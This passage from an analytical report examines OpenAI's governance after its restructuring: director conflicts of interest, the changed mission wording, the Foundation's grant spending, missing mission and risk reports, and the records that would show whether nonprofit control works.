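*OpenAI Report Card* calls these transactions "self-dealing", which is partly an inference. The shareholdings prove that the directors had conflicts, but not that OpenAI paid too much or chose a worse supplier. A charity or company can properly do business with a director's firm if that director stays out of the decision and the other directors have good evidence that the terms are fair. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look closely at Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells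 shares to the public. Records of who voted and what the competing offers were would probably settle most of the dispute.

### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI's tax returns used to describe a mission of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the mission statement in its return for 2024 doesn't mention safety. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the statement across nine returns. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) explains that the IRS can use the wording to judge whether a charity is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption.

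*OpenAI Report Card* overstates the deletion of "safely" from the tax form by treating it as the removal of safety from the mission. OpenAI's Charter had already stated the mission without that word in 2018, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Not For Private Gain found that the legal mission hadn't changed. The recapitalisation also added a binding rule on safety decisions to the company's certificate of incorporation, which matters far more than the wording of a tax form. The website also says that four safety teams have closed since the restructuring, but its own details spread the closures over roughly two years, and OpenAI disbanded the first team in 2024.

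Mission statements are a poor test of control. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes very similar promises to benefit humanity from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have three different structures. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, although its legal purpose doesn't require it to build AGI. This mismatch is more telling, because staff who think the mission is to build AGI may see a delay as a failure, when it could be a way of carrying out the legal purpose.

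### A huge fortune and small grants

The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. Nearly all of this was one round of grants announced in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that 208 organisations shared it, for work such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

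Comparing the nonprofit's 2025 grants with its year-end wealth is unfair, because it received its enormous stake only in late October. It began the year with about $14 million on hand, according to the New York Times report that Slashdot quotes. Its grants grew more than fivefold from $7.6 million in 2024.

The Foundation has had time to plan since then, so 2026 is a better test, and its giving has changed substantially. In March it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. Inside Philanthropy (2026) adds that the Foundation's fund for community groups gave another $9.5 million in June and planned $50 million more by the end of the year.

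But $1 billion is only 0.6% of $167 billion, far below the 5% a year that a private foundation would have to pay out. OpenAI promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks when it restructured, without saying how long this would take. If the Foundation keeps approving $1 billion every eight months, committing the full sum will take nearly 17 years.

Taylor's main argument for the recapitalisation was that the nonprofit would have money to spend before AGI arrived. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he believes that, the Foundation ought to be spending much faster. It has two decent reasons for spending slowly. Good grants take time to find, and most of its wealth is in shares that don't yet trade on a stock exchange. But OpenAI can arrange large private sales when it wants to, as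 it did in October 2025, when employees sold $6.6 billion of their holdings.

How the Foundation spends its money also matters for control. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money rather than charitable funds. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation is paying for things OpenAI's company would otherwise have bought. Nobody has shown that the company would have paid in this case, but if the Foundation often replaced company spending, it would be turning into the company's public relations budget.

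### The first yearly report

The company's first yearly report on the mission was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, before the deadline. It is unconfirmed whether the company has published one since.

Even a report published on time could be uninformative, because a PBC's own board decides what its yearly report says, as Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits, explains in an article for The Fletcher School. Not For Private Gain has asked for information on eight topics, including what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, how the SSC learned of incidents and whether the SSC would keep its rights if OpenAI sold shares to the public. These are the right questions because OpenAI could answer each with facts that others could check.

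OpenAI's record on other safety reports is mixed. It disclosed several more incidents in September and set up a process for reporting future ones. But the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI disputed a similar accusation about an earlier model in February. If California proved a violation, OpenAI would be fined at most $1 million, which it takes in about every ten minutes. A board that took the mission seriously would want the assessments published regardless of the fine.

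### Early signs that control is failing

Neglected safety rules are an early, publicly visible sign that nonprofit control may not be working. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, calls for a review at least once a year. In September it was 17 months old and still didn't reflect the company's new structure. By then OpenAI had concluded that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, but the framework didn't yet specify safeguards for that level. The company had announced in August that it would update the framework. An attentive SSC should have asked for the update in the spring, before the company needed the new rules.

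In May OpenAI also published a narrower framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It applies mostly to models in use outside the company, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models that staff use internally. Both were in force in September, so the weaker framework had not replaced the stronger one, as critics fear it will. Withdrawing the Preparedness Framework without an equally strict replacement would be a serious warning sign, especially after an incident that began inside OpenAI's own systems.

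Changes among the directors would be another clue. Kolter and Christiano are the only ones who don't also sit on the company's board, so an unexplained resignation by either should worry people. It would be worse if the board left the seat empty for months or put one of them on the company's board too. Public disagreement between them and the other directors might show that the nonprofit was doing its job, even though it would look bad for OpenAI.

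The planned share sale will be another test, because outsiders can compare the prospectus with the promises made to the states. They should look for a narrow definition of safety, new conditions on the SSC's right to stop a release, or more ways for shareholders to remove directors.

### Records that would settle the unknowns

| Unknown | Record that OpenAI would have to publish |
|---|---|
| When the SSC heard about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack | A dated list of what staff told the committee and how it replied |
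| Whether the SSC has overruled managers | The minutes on both delays, with management's original recommendations |
| What counts as a safety decision | The contract giving the SSC its approval right, and the board's resolution on its authority |
| Who does the work of oversight | The agreement under which the company supports the Foundation, with a budget and staff numbers |
| Whether directors stayed out of deals that could enrich them | The conflict-of-interest policy, and the votes on Cerebras, Helion and Sierra |
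| Whether the company has reported on its mission | The yearly report, with the date of publication |

OpenAI could remove technical details that would help attackers. The contract and the board's resolution should need very few cuts because they concern who may decide what, so OpenAI has little excuse for keeping them private. The list of warnings is the most valuable record because it would show whether, in the ten days before the tests resumed, the people with the power to stop them knew of a reason to do so.
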